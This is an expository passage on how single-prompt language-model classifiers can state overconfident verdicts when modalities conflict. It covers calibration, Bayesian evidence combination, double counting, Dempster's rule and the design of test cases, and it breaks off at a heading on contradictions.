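# Overconfident verdicts when one language-model prompt must weigh conflicting evidence

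## What a single-prompt verdict is, and when it is too sure

A large language model can serve as a classifier that reads a description of a case, picks a label from a short list and estimates the probability that the label is right. Uses include flagging fake accounts, recognising emotion in recorded speech, answering medical questions and screening payments. The evidence often comes in several kinds, and the simplest design, a single-prompt classifier, puts all of it into one prompt and asks for one response. When the kinds of evidence point to different labels, the classifier still has to return an answer, and the probability it gives can be far higher than the evidence supports.

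### A bot with an academic persona

*MAG-Bot* (Zhao and Qi, 2026) describes such a case. Zhao and Qi took accounts from TwiBot-22, a public dataset of Twitter accounts labelled as bot or human, and turned each into a dossier of profile metadata, statistics on posting behaviour and language, contextual cues such as list memberships, and up to 20 recent tweets. One account had a plausible name, a location and more than three years of history, but only nine collected tweets, including a thank-you and the announcement of a paper. It looked like an academic who seldom posts, but it is labelled a bot in the dataset.

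A language model given the whole dossier in one prompt returned "human" at 0.88. Zhao and Qi also ran a second system, in which three separate prompts each received part of the evidence. The prompt with the activity data returned "bot" at 0.72, citing the account's extremely thin footprint. The prompt with the language data leaned towards "human", and the one with the biography and context gave a mixed report. A final prompt, which received only these reports, returned "bot" at 0.58. A model or rule that combines separate reports like this is called a judge. Zhao and Qi explain the first result by suggesting that a single prompt may give too much weight to whichever part of the evidence first looks human.

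A classifier's verdict is the label it returns, which may be definite, like "human", or may be "uncertain". Its confidence is the probability attached to that verdict. The 0.88 is a stated confidence, which the model wrote in its answer beside the label. The other common source of confidence is the token probability, the probability the model assigns to the word or letter that gives its answer.

These two numbers can differ widely, so it is hard to use a confidence figure without knowing which kind it is. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, gave five models 500 multiple-choice medical questions, and in one version they replaced the correct option with "insufficient information to determine the correct answer". In that version, Llama 3's stated confidence averaged 0.97, while its token probability averaged 0.28, barely above the 0.25 expected from an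 even split over four options. For GPT-4o, the two averages were close, at 0.86 and 0.88.

### What counts as a modality, and as a conflict

In technical use, a modality is usually a channel such as vision or sound. Here it means any one kind of evidence given to the model, whether image, audio, text, account metadata or writing style, because several of the relevant studies test kinds of evidence that involve no separate sense. The parts of the bot dossier, which Zhao and Qi call "evidence views", all reached the model as text and numbers. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) sets written summaries against numerical observations and the outputs of external tools, and finds that models follow the more recent source more consistently than they follow explicit information about reliability. A result from one setting may not hold in another, since a model can misread a blurred photograph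 in a way that has no counterpart in a column of follower counts.

For conflict there is a formal definition. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, take an image *I*, a text *T* and a question *Q*, and write *M* for the model. The input is in conflict when

*M*(*Q*, *I*) ≠ *M*(*Q*, *T*),

that is, when the answer from the image alone differs from the answer from the text alone. In their example the question is the colour of a square. The image shows a red square, and the text states that the square has the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings, which are blue. Putting the same question to the model with only one modality present is a single-modality run. With more than two modalities, a conflict exists when at least two of these runs give different labels.

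This definition depends on the model. If a model mistakes a red square for an orange one and the text says red, the input is a conflict for that model, but not for a model that sees the color correctly. *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) instead defines a conflict as two parts of the input, from different modalities, that support contradictory answers. That definition applies to every model, but someone has to judge what each part supports. The bot account fits both definitions fairly well, though it fits the first only approximately because the three partial prompts had their own instructions and did not simply repeat the question from the single prompt.

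Evidence can conflict and still support a clear answer. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) started with video, audio and text that all presented the same thing, such as a barking dog, and then replaced one, two or all three with material about something else. Each question had five options, one of which was to abstain from giving a definite label. Human annotators abstained in fewer than 2% of cases when two modalities were replaced, because the remaining one was usually enough to answer the question, and in about 98% when all three were replaced.

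### Calibration and the overconfidence gap

Confidence is calibrated when it agrees with accuracy. In the notation of Tahermazandarani and colleagues, with *ŷ* for the label returned, *y* for the true label and *c* for the confidence, the condition is

P(*ŷ* = *y* | *c* = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* between 0 and 1.

A perfectly calibrated classifier is wrong on 12 of every 100 verdicts it gives at 0.88. The bot account could be one of those 12, so it isn't enough to judge calibration by itself. Zhao and Qi measured both of their systems on accuracy and related metrics, but not on calibration.

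Measuring overconfidence requires a set of cases. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as mean confidence minus accuracy on the set, which we call the overconfidence gap. Suppose a classifier gives 100 verdicts, 60 of them at 0.9 confidence and 40 at 0.6. Its mean confidence is 0.78, so if 65 verdicts are right, the gap is 0.13, or 13 percentage points.

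If 78 are right, the gap is zero, but the classifier may still be badly calibrated. It could be right on 42 of the 60 confident verdicts (70%) and 36 of the 40 hesitant ones (90%), for a total of 78. Its confidence would then be too high on the confident verdicts and too low on the hesitant ones, and the two errors would cancel. Errors can also cancel between kinds of case, so a large gap on a few conflicting cases can disappear when averaged with many easy ones. A test therefore needs a conflict set, made up of the cases with a modality conflict and scored separately from the rest.

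### Two ways to be confident about an uncertain case

When people complain that a model is "confident about an uncertain case", they may mean that it returns a definite label with high confidence although the evidence is balanced, or that it returns the label "uncertain" with high confidence.

The benchmark of Al Nazi and colleagues produced examples of both. In its synthetic half, with all three modalities replaced and no step-by-step reasoning, the open model VideoLLaMA2 abstained on only 15% of cases, and its mean confidence was still 73%. Gemini 2.5 abstained on 60% of the same cases, with a mean confidence of 97%. That mean covers both abstentions and definite answers, but because confidence cannot exceed 100%, the abstentions must have averaged at least about 95% and the definite answers at least about 92%.

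Whether 0.95 confidence in an abstention is a mistake depends on what the number refers to. In this benchmark, abstention is one of the options and annotators marked the cases where it is correct, so confidence in it can be checked like confidence in any other answer. A bot-detection test has no such category, because every account is either a bot or a human. There, "uncertain, 0.9" could mean that the evidence is almost certainly insufficient, or that the model strongly favours one label but has declined to give it, and the true labels can't show which. Even where abstentions can be checked, the confidence attached to them may be uninformative. *Veri-R1* (2025), a study of models that check claims against evidence, reports that higher confidence in "not enough info" verdicts did not consistently go with higher accuracy.

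### Why general overconfidence does not settle the matter

Language models are often overconfident even when no modalities conflict, so inflated confidence on a conflicting case may have nothing to do with the conflict.

Tests of this general tendency have used very different tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, compared a model's stated chances of resolving 100 open conjectures in geometry with what it then resolved. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) collected stated confidences on question-answering tasks. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, had 19 models label face portraits as real or AI-generated. Michael and colleagues asked 11 models to guess a person's age at death from the person's sex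 and an age they had already reached, and to state the chance that the guess was off by no more than a given number of years.

| Test | Model | Mean confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits, real or AI (Kim and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9 | 92.8 | 0.1 |
| Question answering (*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*) | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 98 | about 82 | about 16 |
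| Open conjectures (Khaitan and colleagues) | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 61.7 | 10.3 | 51.4 |
| Medical questions, correct option present (Tahermazandarani and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 80.9 | 82.8 | −1.9 |
| Medical questions, correct option removed (Tahermazandarani and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 69.1 | 19.2 | 49.9 |
| Age at death, within 20 years (Michael and colleagues) | 11 models | 80.5 | 92.0 | −11.5 |
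| Age at death, within 1 year (Michael and colleagues) | 11 models | 34.2 | 9.6 | 24.6 |

The first three rows are all versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, yet their gaps range from zero to 51 points, so the gap evidently depends on the task as well as the model. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether pieces of text contained a given kind of error. Across five models that return a probability for each label, the dataset accounted for 58% of the variance in the gap and the model for 15%. Not every model is overconfident. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question it was asked in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

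The last two rows of the table show what psychologists call the hard-easy effect, in which accuracy falls faster than confidence as questions get harder, widening the gap between them. Cases with conflicting evidence are usually harder than ordinary ones, so the gap should be wider on them even if the conflict itself has no effect. Damaged input has a similar effect. In *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), corrupting the text, images and audio together raised the mean calibration error of four models from 5.8 to 10.5 points.

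The GPT-5 rows also show that good calibration on ordinary questions is weak evidence of good calibration on a special set. The 50-point gap needs some care to interpret, because the questions still contained all their information and only the correct option was missing. A model that chose the nearest remaining option had not necessarily overlooked a lack of evidence.

To show that conflict causes overconfidence, a tester has to show that the gap between confidence and accuracy is wider when the modalities disagree than on equally hard cases in which they agree. Al Nazi and colleagues' figures for Gemini 2.5 suggest that it is. The gap was 3 points when all three modalities matched, 8 with one replaced, 28 with two and 37 with all three. It grew because accuracy fell much more than confidence, which dropped only from 99.7% to 96.9%. But the matching cases were also the easy ones, so difficulty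 could explain part of the growth.

Blaming the single prompt requires a further comparison between one prompt that contains all the evidence and several that each contain part of it. Al Nazi and colleagues presented the modalities together throughout, so their results do not bear on this. The bot account does provide such a comparison, with 0.88 for the wrong label from the single prompt and 0.58 for the right one from the partial prompts, but the instructions also differed. Zhao and Qi had rewritten two of the three partial prompts after diagnosing errors of this sort. The single prompt included a caution against treating sparse activity as evidence of a bot, whereas the rewritten activity prompt allowed the model to count it towards that verdict along with other weak signs. For an account with nine collected tweets, that difference alone might have changed the verdict. A fair comparison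 would keep the model, the evidence and the instructions the same and change only whether the evidence is presented together.

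## How sure a verdict should be when the evidence conflicts

The overconfidence gap describes a set of cases, so it cannot show whether 0.88 was too high for one account. To judge a single case, a tester needs the probability that the evidence in that case supports, which statisticians call the posterior probability. The tester can calculate it with Bayes' rule by knowing how common each label is, how reliable each source is and whether the sources tend to make the same mistakes. Nobody knows all of this precisely outside artificial examples, but even rough values can show that a stated confidence is higher than the evidence supports.

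### Combining independent sources

Take two labels, bot and human, and two pieces of evidence, *E*₁ and *E*₂. Bayes' rule states that

P(bot | *E*₁, *E*₂) = P(*E*₁, *E*₂ | bot) × P(bot) / P(*E*₁, *E*₂).

Dividing this by the same expression for "human" removes the denominator and leaves a ratio of probabilities, or odds. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the label, so that among bots (and likewise among humans) one reveals nothing about the other, the joint term splits in two:

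posterior odds = prior odds × [P(*E*₁ | bot) / P(*E*₁ | human)] × [P(*E*₂ | bot) / P(*E*₂ | human)].

Each bracket is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is under one label than under the other. Odds of *o* correspond to a probability of *o*/(1 + *o*).

Suppose a source gives the right label with probability *r*, whether that label is "bot" or "human". A report of "bot" then multiplies the odds of a bot by *r*/(1 − *r*), and a report of "human" divides them by the same number. The calculation below starts from even prior odds.

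| Reliability of sources for "bot" | Reliability of sources for "human" | Odds of a bot | Probability of a bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 4 × 1/4 = 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 9 × 3/7 = 3.86 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 and an independent 0.7 | 9 × 3/7 × 3/7 = 1.65 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 and a copy of the same report | 9 × 3/7 × 1 = 3.86 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | none | 9 × 7/3 = 21 | 0.95 |

In the second row, a classifier that answers "bot" at 0.9 has picked the better label, but the stronger source alone would justify that confidence, so the classifier has ignored the weaker source. At 0.95, it would be counting the weaker source as evidence for "bot".

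The prior odds matter as much as any source. If only one account in ten is a bot, the second row becomes 3.86 × 1/9 = 0.43, a probability of 0.30, and the better verdict is "human". The right confidence therefore differs between a test set with equal numbers of bots and humans and a live stream of accounts. The calculation must also count the prior only once. If two single-modality runs in the same population each return "bot" at 0.5, each has raised the odds from 1/9 to 1, a likelihood ratio of 9. Together they give odds of 1/9 × 9 × 9 = 9, a probability of 0.90, whereas averaging the two confidences would give 0.50.

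The same arithmetic offers a rough check on the bot with the academic persona. One partial prompt returned "bot" at 0.72, or odds of about 2.6 to 1. For the whole dossier to support "human" at 0.88, or 7.3 to 1, the other two parts would have to favour "human" by about 19 to 1, as much as one source of reliability 0.95. But one of them only leaned towards "human", and the other gave a mixed report. The judge's answer, "bot" at 0.58, requires those two parts to favour "human" by only 1.9 to 1, which fits their reports much better. The check assumes even prior odds, independent parts and a well-calibrated 0.72, so it makes the 0.88 look doubtful but doesn't prove it wrong.

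Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) uses this form for a text *t* and an image *v* that support different answers:

log posterior odds = text term + image term + prior term.

The ideal observer in that study is "calibrated" in the sense that each modality shifts the log-odds as much in combination as it does alone. A tester can therefore check a single case by running the model on each modality separately, adding the log-odds shifts, and comparing the result with the model's verdict on all the evidence. This check requires the single-modality confidences to be accurate. If one run returns "bot" at 0.95 and another returns "human" at 0.70, the sum supports "bot" at 0.89. But if the model's verdicts at 0.95 are right only 80% of the time, the proper figure is 0.63.

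Labels leave no room for compromise, so disagreement has to appear in the probability. With quantities, two sources can meet in the middle. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) uses as its standard a weighted average of the answer from text and the answer from the image, with

*w*(text) = (1/σ²(text)) / (1/σ²(text) + 1/σ²(image)),

where σ² is the variance of the model's answers from that modality alone. If answers from the image scatter twice as widely as answers from the text, the text gets a weight of 0.8 and the image 0.2.

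Some models come fairly close to such weights. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) reports an experiment in which an image showed a marker on a ruler as a blob, with varying blur, and a sentence gave a slightly different reading. All six models tested gave the image more weight when an ideal observer would have. However, their mean weights on the image ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, against ideal weights of 0.15 to 0.54, so at least one model almost ignored the image. The two models that were worst at reading the ruler also fell furthest below the ideal, even though the ideal weights already accounted for each model's own errors. These results cover only the models' answers, and a model could weight its sources correctly and still be far too confident in the result.

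### Counting the same evidence twice

The fourth row of the table follows from the joint likelihood of two reports, P(*E*₂ | label) × P(*E*₃ | *E*₂, label). When the second report is a copy of the first, its content is certain once the first is known, whichever label is true. The second factor is then 1 for both labels, so the copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the odds.

A classifier that treats the copy as independent double-counts the evidence. In the example, this lowers the probability of a bot from 0.79 to 0.62, and a second copy would lower it to 0.41, which changes the verdict. When no other evidence opposes the copies, double counting makes the classifier overconfident. Five copies of one report with reliability 0.7, counted as independent, give a probability of 0.99.

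Multimodal prompts rarely contain exact copies of the same evidence, but their items often overlap. A transcript comes from the recording that accompanies it, and whoever runs a fake account usually writes both the biography and the posts. If the operator is posing as an academic, both will look academic, so the second adds much less evidence than the first. In *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, Denœux (2007) gives the general principle that "no elementary item of evidence should be counted twice", and adds that the relation between overlapping items is often almost impossible to describe.

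Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, avoided that difficulty by constructing cases in which they knew the relation exactly. Each of their 2,976 artificial worlds had a hidden state, 0 or 1, and two sources that issued three reports each. Each report was right with probability 0.65. The worlds varied in their dependence δ, the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source. At δ = 0 a source's three reports erred independently despite sharing a source label, and at δ = 1 they were always identical. The prompt gave the prior, the reliability, the dependence and the source of every report, so each world had an exact posterior to compare with a model's answer.

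The second column below gives their figures for how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are equivalent to. The last two columns follow from these weights, assuming even prior odds.

| Dependence δ | Worth of three agreeing reports | Probability of state 1 if all six reports favour it | Probability of state 1 if one source favours it 3 to 0 and the other opposes it 2 to 1 |
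|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.78 | cannot occur |

Six identical votes can justify a confidence anywhere from 0.78 to 0.98, depending on how dependent the reports are on one another. In the conflicting case, the justified verdict ranges from fairly firm to almost none. A confidence that suits one level of dependence is badly wrong at another, and the wording of the reports may not show which level applies.

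### Why an instruction to count once can backfire

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested a version of this by telling the model to use only the earliest report from each source. They scored each answer, with and without the instruction, by its squared distance from the exact posterior.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did not need the instruction. Without it, all but three of their combined 5,952 answers were within 0.001 of the exact posterior. With it, they followed the rule to the same precision in every world. When the reports were independent, following the rule meant discarding four useful reports out of six, and the mean squared distance from the exact posterior rose from almost zero to 0.044, a typical error of about 0.21 in the probability. At δ = 1, where the discarded reports were redundant, the instruction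 made no difference to either model.

The same instruction improved GPT-6 Luna's answers on the same independent reports. Without it, Luna's answers leaned heavily towards the prior and repeated it in more than half of all worlds. Their squared distance was 0.079, worse than the 0.044 Luna would have had by following the rule. The instruction reduced the distance to 0.065. This improvement did not come from following the rule, since Luna matched the rule's answer in only one of the 415 worlds at δ = 0 where that answer differed from the prior. The instruction appears to have moved Luna's answers away from the prior in roughly the right direction.

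Claude Haiku 5.5 did overcount. Without the instruction, it gave three identical reports the weight of 2.9 independent ones, when the correct weight is 1. Two open models overcounted more, with weights of 3.4 for Qwen2.5-32B and 5.5 for Gemma 3 27B. With the instruction, Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 0.030 when the reports were copies but lost 0.030 when they were independent.

A softer note stated that copies add nothing and that separate reports from one source may add something. It did almost no harm, never making any of the four closed models worse by more than 0.0002. But it helped less than the strict instruction in some of the cases where a model needed help, including Haiku's with copied reports. Shao and colleagues advise running both prompts on labelled cases and comparing their squared errors, which estimates the gain even when the exact posterior is unknown.

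All of this evidence comes from short text reports with their sources marked. None of it involves images or recordings, and the study did not test whether a model recognises that a transcript and a voice share an origin. The near-perfect results also depended on the disclosed numbers. When a follow-up on 998 worlds replaced the dependence figures with a verbal description, Opus came within 0.001 of the full-information posterior in 319 worlds and Sol in 435. With the figures, both had done so in all 998. Part of that drop is unavoidable because the models had less information, and an ordinary dossier gives them even less.

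### How a formal rule can turn conflict into certainty

Combining the evidence with a formula instead of a language model can also fail when the evidence conflicts. The best-known case involves Dempster's rule.

Dempster's rule belongs to the theory of belief functions, in which a source distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of labels. Mass on a single label supports that label, while mass on the set of all labels represents ignorance. The rule combines two sources by multiplying every mass from the first by every mass from the second and assigning each product to the set of labels that the two original sets share. If the sets share no labels, the product counts as conflict, and the sum of these products is *K*. The rule discards them and divides the remaining masses by 1 − *K*.

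Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, imagined two doctors examining one patient. The first gives 0.99 to diagnosis A and 0.01 to C. The second gives 0.99 to B and 0.01 to C.

| | Second doctor: B, 0.99 | Second doctor: C, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor: A, 0.99 | contradiction, 0.9801 | contradiction, 0.0099 |
| First doctor: C, 0.01 | contradiction, 0.0099 | C, 0.0001 |

The conflict *K* is 0.9999. The remaining 0.0001 is all on C, and dividing it by 1 − *K*, which is also 0.0001, gives 1. The rule returns certainty in a diagnosis that both doctors thought very unlikely. *An Introduction to the DSm Theory* generalises the example by replacing the two values of 0.01 with any positive numbers, however small, and the result is still certainty in C.

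The odds calculation would give the same result here. When sources put mass only on single labels, Dempster's rule multiplies their probabilities and rescales, as Bayes' rule does with independent sources and an even prior. The trouble comes from the zeros, because the first doctor has ruled out B completely and the second has ruled out A. If both are right about that, C is the only diagnosis left and certainty is correct. But if each doctor moves a probability of 0.001 from his own favourite to the other's, the result becomes 0.476 for A, 0.476 for B and 0.048 for C. Anyone who puts a model's stated confidences into a formula should therefore distrust values of exactly 0 and 1.

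Defenders of the rule reply that the example misdescribes the situation. Pichon (2024), in *Reliability and Dependence in the Combination of Evidence*, spells out the conditions under which Dempster's rule is valid: the sources must be independent and both must be reliable. Two doctors who are almost certain of different diagnoses can hardly both be reliable. If each source has some probability α of being useless, like a stopped watch consulted for the time, the remedy is to discount it before combining. In Denœux's notation, with *m* for the source's masses and *m*(Ω) for complete ignorance, the discounted source is

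(1 − α) *m* + α *m*(Ω).

Other assumptions lead to other rules. If at least one source is reliable and nobody knows which, the appropriate rule joins the labels with "or". In R Project's *Zadeh Example*, this rule puts 0.98 of the mass on "A or B". *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap--Dunn logic* (2022) describes two other options, which assign the conflicting mass either to the set of all labels, as if there were no information, or to the empty set, to record the contradiction.

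| Treatment of Zadeh's example | A | B | C | Mass not given to one diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both doctors discounted by 20% first | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.11, ignorance |
| At least one doctor reliable | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999, nearly all of it on "A or B" |
| Conflict assigned to all labels | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999, ignorance |
| Conflict left on the empty set | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999, contradiction |

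Rolf Haenni used the 20% rate in his reply to Zadeh. *DSmT*, which proposes a rival theory, asks why he did not choose 15% or 22%, and objects that two sources can conflict without either being unreliable. The exact rate matters less than the first objection suggests, because a rate of 5% would give A and B 0.48 each and still leave C at 0.01. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* makes a stronger objection, rejecting discounting as a repair applied after a bad result. A tester can address this by estimating each modality's reliability on labelled cases in advance and using the same rate whether or not the modalities agree.

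Reporting *K* is also useful because a single probability doesn't show why it is low. Two sources of reliability 0.99 that disagree yield 0.50, and so does a complete lack of evidence. In the first case it would help to find out which source is wrong, while in the second somebody has to collect more evidence. An answer of "uncertain" doesn't distinguish the two cases either. *Infinite classes of counter-examples* points out that a cut-off of 0.70 for *K* would accept a result at 0.6999 and reject one at 0.7001. Reporting *K* next to the verdict instead of applying a cut-off avoids this problem.

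Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, computed conflict and ignorance separately inside four open models. They treated the features just before a model's output scores as evidence for or against each possible output, and combined that evidence with Dempster's rule. High conflict tended to accompany hallucinations, while high ignorance tended to accompany inputs unlike the training data. The method needs access to the model's internals, and the conflict it measures among internal features may not come from a disagreement between image and text.

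### When the conflict is the evidence

Unlike in the cases so far, disagreement between pieces of evidence should raise confidence in some labels, most clearly sarcasm. *Commander-GPT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for detecting sarcasm in posts with images, gives the example of a cheerful text next to an annoyed face in a chaotic scene. The text and the face each look sincere alone, and only the mismatch between them suggests that the writer means the opposite of what the text says.

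Invented figures show how strong such evidence can be. Suppose that sarcastic and sincere posts are equally common, that text and face disagree in 90% of sarcastic posts and 5% of sincere ones, and that in both groups half of the texts are cheerful and half of the faces are annoyed. A cheerful text and an annoyed face then each have a likelihood ratio of 1, so treating them as independent leaves the probability of sarcasm at 0.50. But they occur together in 45% of sarcastic posts and 2.5% of sincere ones, a ratio of 18, which raises the probability to 0.95. A classifier that answered "sarcastic" with 0.95 confidence would be calibrated, and lowering its confidence because text and face disagree would be a mistake.

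The independence assumption fails here in the opposite direction from double counting, because the text and the face together carry more information than the sum of what each carries alone. The question put to the model also matters. Runs on the text alone and the face alone give contradictory answers about sentiment, but if the model is asked whether the post is sarcastic, both runs may well return "no", so that they agree and are both wrong.

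A genuine photograph with a caption about another event works the same way. The photograph shows no sign of manipulation and the caption may even be true, yet the post misleads. For *XFACTA*, Xiao, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 real and 1,200 fake posts from the platform X and marked the fake ones that used a photograph out of context. They then asked GPT-4o to label a development set of 240 posts as real or fake, with various kinds of search results added. GPT-4o performed as follows on the out-of-context posts.

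| Evidence added to the post | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8 | 77.0 |
| Text found by searching for the photograph | 83.3 | 85.2 |
| Text found by searching for the caption | 77.1 | 84.0 |
| Text found with questions written by a language model | 60.4 | 88.7 |

With no added evidence, GPT-4o was less confident than its accuracy warranted. But that accuracy overstates its ability, because it also called about half of the real posts fake. In the last row, confidence exceeded accuracy by 28 points. Xiao and colleagues attribute confident errors of this kind to searches that miss the reason a post is fake. Pages confirming that an event took place support the caption but don't show where the photograph came from. A classifier that counts them in favour of the whole post is treating evidence about the event as evidence about the photograph. Searching for the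 photograph addresses its origin directly, and with that search confidence and accuracy nearly matched. The development set has only 120 fake posts, so differences of a few points mean little, but the 28-point gap is too large to dismiss.

The more often a mismatch occurs in honest material, the less confidence it justifies in a verdict of "fake". When GPT-4o reasoned in several explicit steps, its accuracy on fake posts rose from 78.3% to 90.8%, while its accuracy on real posts fell from 98.3% to 91.7%. Some of the new errors were on posts by reputable news organisations that had illustrated a true story with a picture from an unrelated event. Xiao and colleagues consider this strictness beneficial, but it hurts calibration, because every such post among the real ones lowers the likelihood ratio of a mismatch.

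## Building test cases in which the modalities disagree

The most reliable way to make agreeing cases as hard as conflicting ones is to build both from the same material and change only whether the modalities agree.

In an invented example, an insurance claim contains a photograph of a car with a crushed front bumper and a short statement by the driver. The classifier has to decide whether the damage is at the front or the rear.

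### From one claim to ten prompts

The first step is to run the model on each modality alone. The photograph should produce "front", and each version of the statement should produce the label it was written to support. If the model cannot read the photograph, a verdict that follows the statement does not show how the model handles conflict. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) screened 2,000 image-text conflicts this way in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*. They used weak models to pick out easy-to-read cases, and three people checked each one. The models under test then scored over 95% from either modality alone.

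If a model could answer from memory, the screening should also cover what it already believes. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) put each question to a model five times without any evidence and kept it only if all five answers agreed. From one dataset of 9,544 questions, this left 4,049 for GPT-4o but only 589 for LLaVA-v1.6-34B. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) also requires the model to recognise the person, building or artwork in question. This kind of screening gives each model a different test set, so a fair comparison should use only the questions that were kept for every model. It also removes the hard-to-read cases, which may be common in practice.

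The next step is to write three versions of the statement, following the design in *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025). A matching text supports the correct answer, a corrupted text is equally relevant but supports a different answer, and an irrelevant text has no bearing on the question. For the claim, the driver could write "A van reversed into my front bumper", "A van reversed into my rear bumper" or "I have been insured with you since March". Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o write the matching and corrupted texts in pairs with similar sentence structure, and took the irrelevant texts from Wikipedia. Two older open models achieved the following accuracy on questions about everyday images.

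| Input | LLaVA-NeXT-7B (%) | Qwen2-VL-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 79.5 | 85.5 |
| Image and matching text | 92.3 | 92.8 |
| Image and corrupted text | 28.7 | 50.8 |
| Image and irrelevant text | 79.4 | 83.7 |

In the last row, extra text did little harm by itself, so the 51- and 35-point falls in the row above must come mainly from the contradiction. Deng and colleagues also ran three models on the texts alone. With corrupted text, the models still answered correctly in 16–19% of cases, which suggests that some of the intended conflicts were not conflicts for those models.

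Finally, the tester presents each combination in both orders. This gives ten prompts for the claim:

| Prompts | Photograph | Statement | Label supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | front | none | front |
| 2 | none | front | front |
| 3 | none | rear | rear |
| 4 | none | insured since March | neither |
| 5 and 6 | front | front | front |
| 7 and 8 | front | rear | conflict |
| 9 and 10 | front | insured since March | front, from the photograph only |

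In each pair, one prompt begins with the photograph and the other with the statement. The order of the answer options can matter too. Zhang and colleagues asked every two-option question in both orders and discarded answers that changed. In a test of confidence it is better to keep these answers, because a model that gives opposite labels with 0.9 confidence when the options are swapped is clearly overconfident.

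### Deciding what the correct answer is

Prompts 7 and 8 have no correct answer until the tester decides what happened to the car or changes the question. The tester can do this in three ways, which allow different measurements.

In the simplest test cases, the tester knows which modality is correct. If an assessor has inspected the car and found the damage at the front, "front" is correct, and accuracy and the overconfidence gap have their usual meanings. Deng and colleagues treated the image as correct throughout. This made practical sense in their test that asked for the brand behind a web page, because a phisher can easily put a false brand name in the page's code. When the code contradicted the screenshot, the accuracy of the open model Molmo-7B-D fell from 87% to 41%, while GPT-4o's stayed at about 89–90%.

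The model may not know what the tester knows. If nothing in the prompt suggests the photograph is more reliable than the statement, the justified confidence in "front" may be close to 0.5, and a model that answers "rear" at 0.5 has made no mistake in weighing the evidence. The prompt should therefore include whatever makes one source more trustworthy. Deng and colleagues, for example, preceded the text with a warning that it might contain errors.

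The question can instead name the modality to report. The answer to "Which bumper does the driver mention?" is "rear", whatever happened to the car. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, paired images with false captions and asked four open models to report either the image or the caption. Compared with runs on the requested modality alone, accuracy fell in almost every combination of model and dataset. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when asked for the caption than when asked for the image. This test measures whether a model can keep its sources apart, but a model could do that perfectly and still weigh the sources badly when asked for a verdict.

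In the third situation, nobody can determine the truth. No assessor has seen the car, and either the photograph or the statement may belong to another claim. Any accuracy figure then depends on an arbitrary choice by the tester. Suppose a model follows the photograph in a share *v* of cases and the statement in the rest, and the tester declares the photograph correct in a share *q* of cases, chosen at random. The expected accuracy is

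*vq* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *q*).

This equals 0.5 for every model if *q* is one half, and if *q* is 1 it equals *v*, so it measures only the model's preference. *Beyond Modality Preference* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) counted how often models gave the image's answer and how often they gave the text's on conflicting inputs. A Qwen3 model gave the image's answer in 47% of cases and the text's in 42%, while LLaVA-OneVision gave them in 33% and 55%. Qwen3 therefore scores 14 points higher than LLaVA-OneVision if the image counts as correct, and 12 points lower if the text does.

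The proper measure for such cases is preference, which Zhang and colleagues calculate by dividing the number of answers that follow the image by the number that follow either source. LLaVA-1.5-7B followed the image in 13% of those answers and the text in the rest. Answers that follow neither source need a separate count. *Consensus or Conflict?* (2025) examined 160 responses to questions whose text sources gave conflicting answers. Of the incorrect responses, 42% picked one answer, 17% merged the answers into something vaguer, and 13% invented information to reconcile them. In the insurance example, a merged answer might put damage at both ends of the car.

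The overconfidence gap depends on accuracy, so it has no meaning for these cases either. But the tester can add "the sources conflict" to the answer options and count that answer as correct.

### CLASH: contradictions as the correct answer

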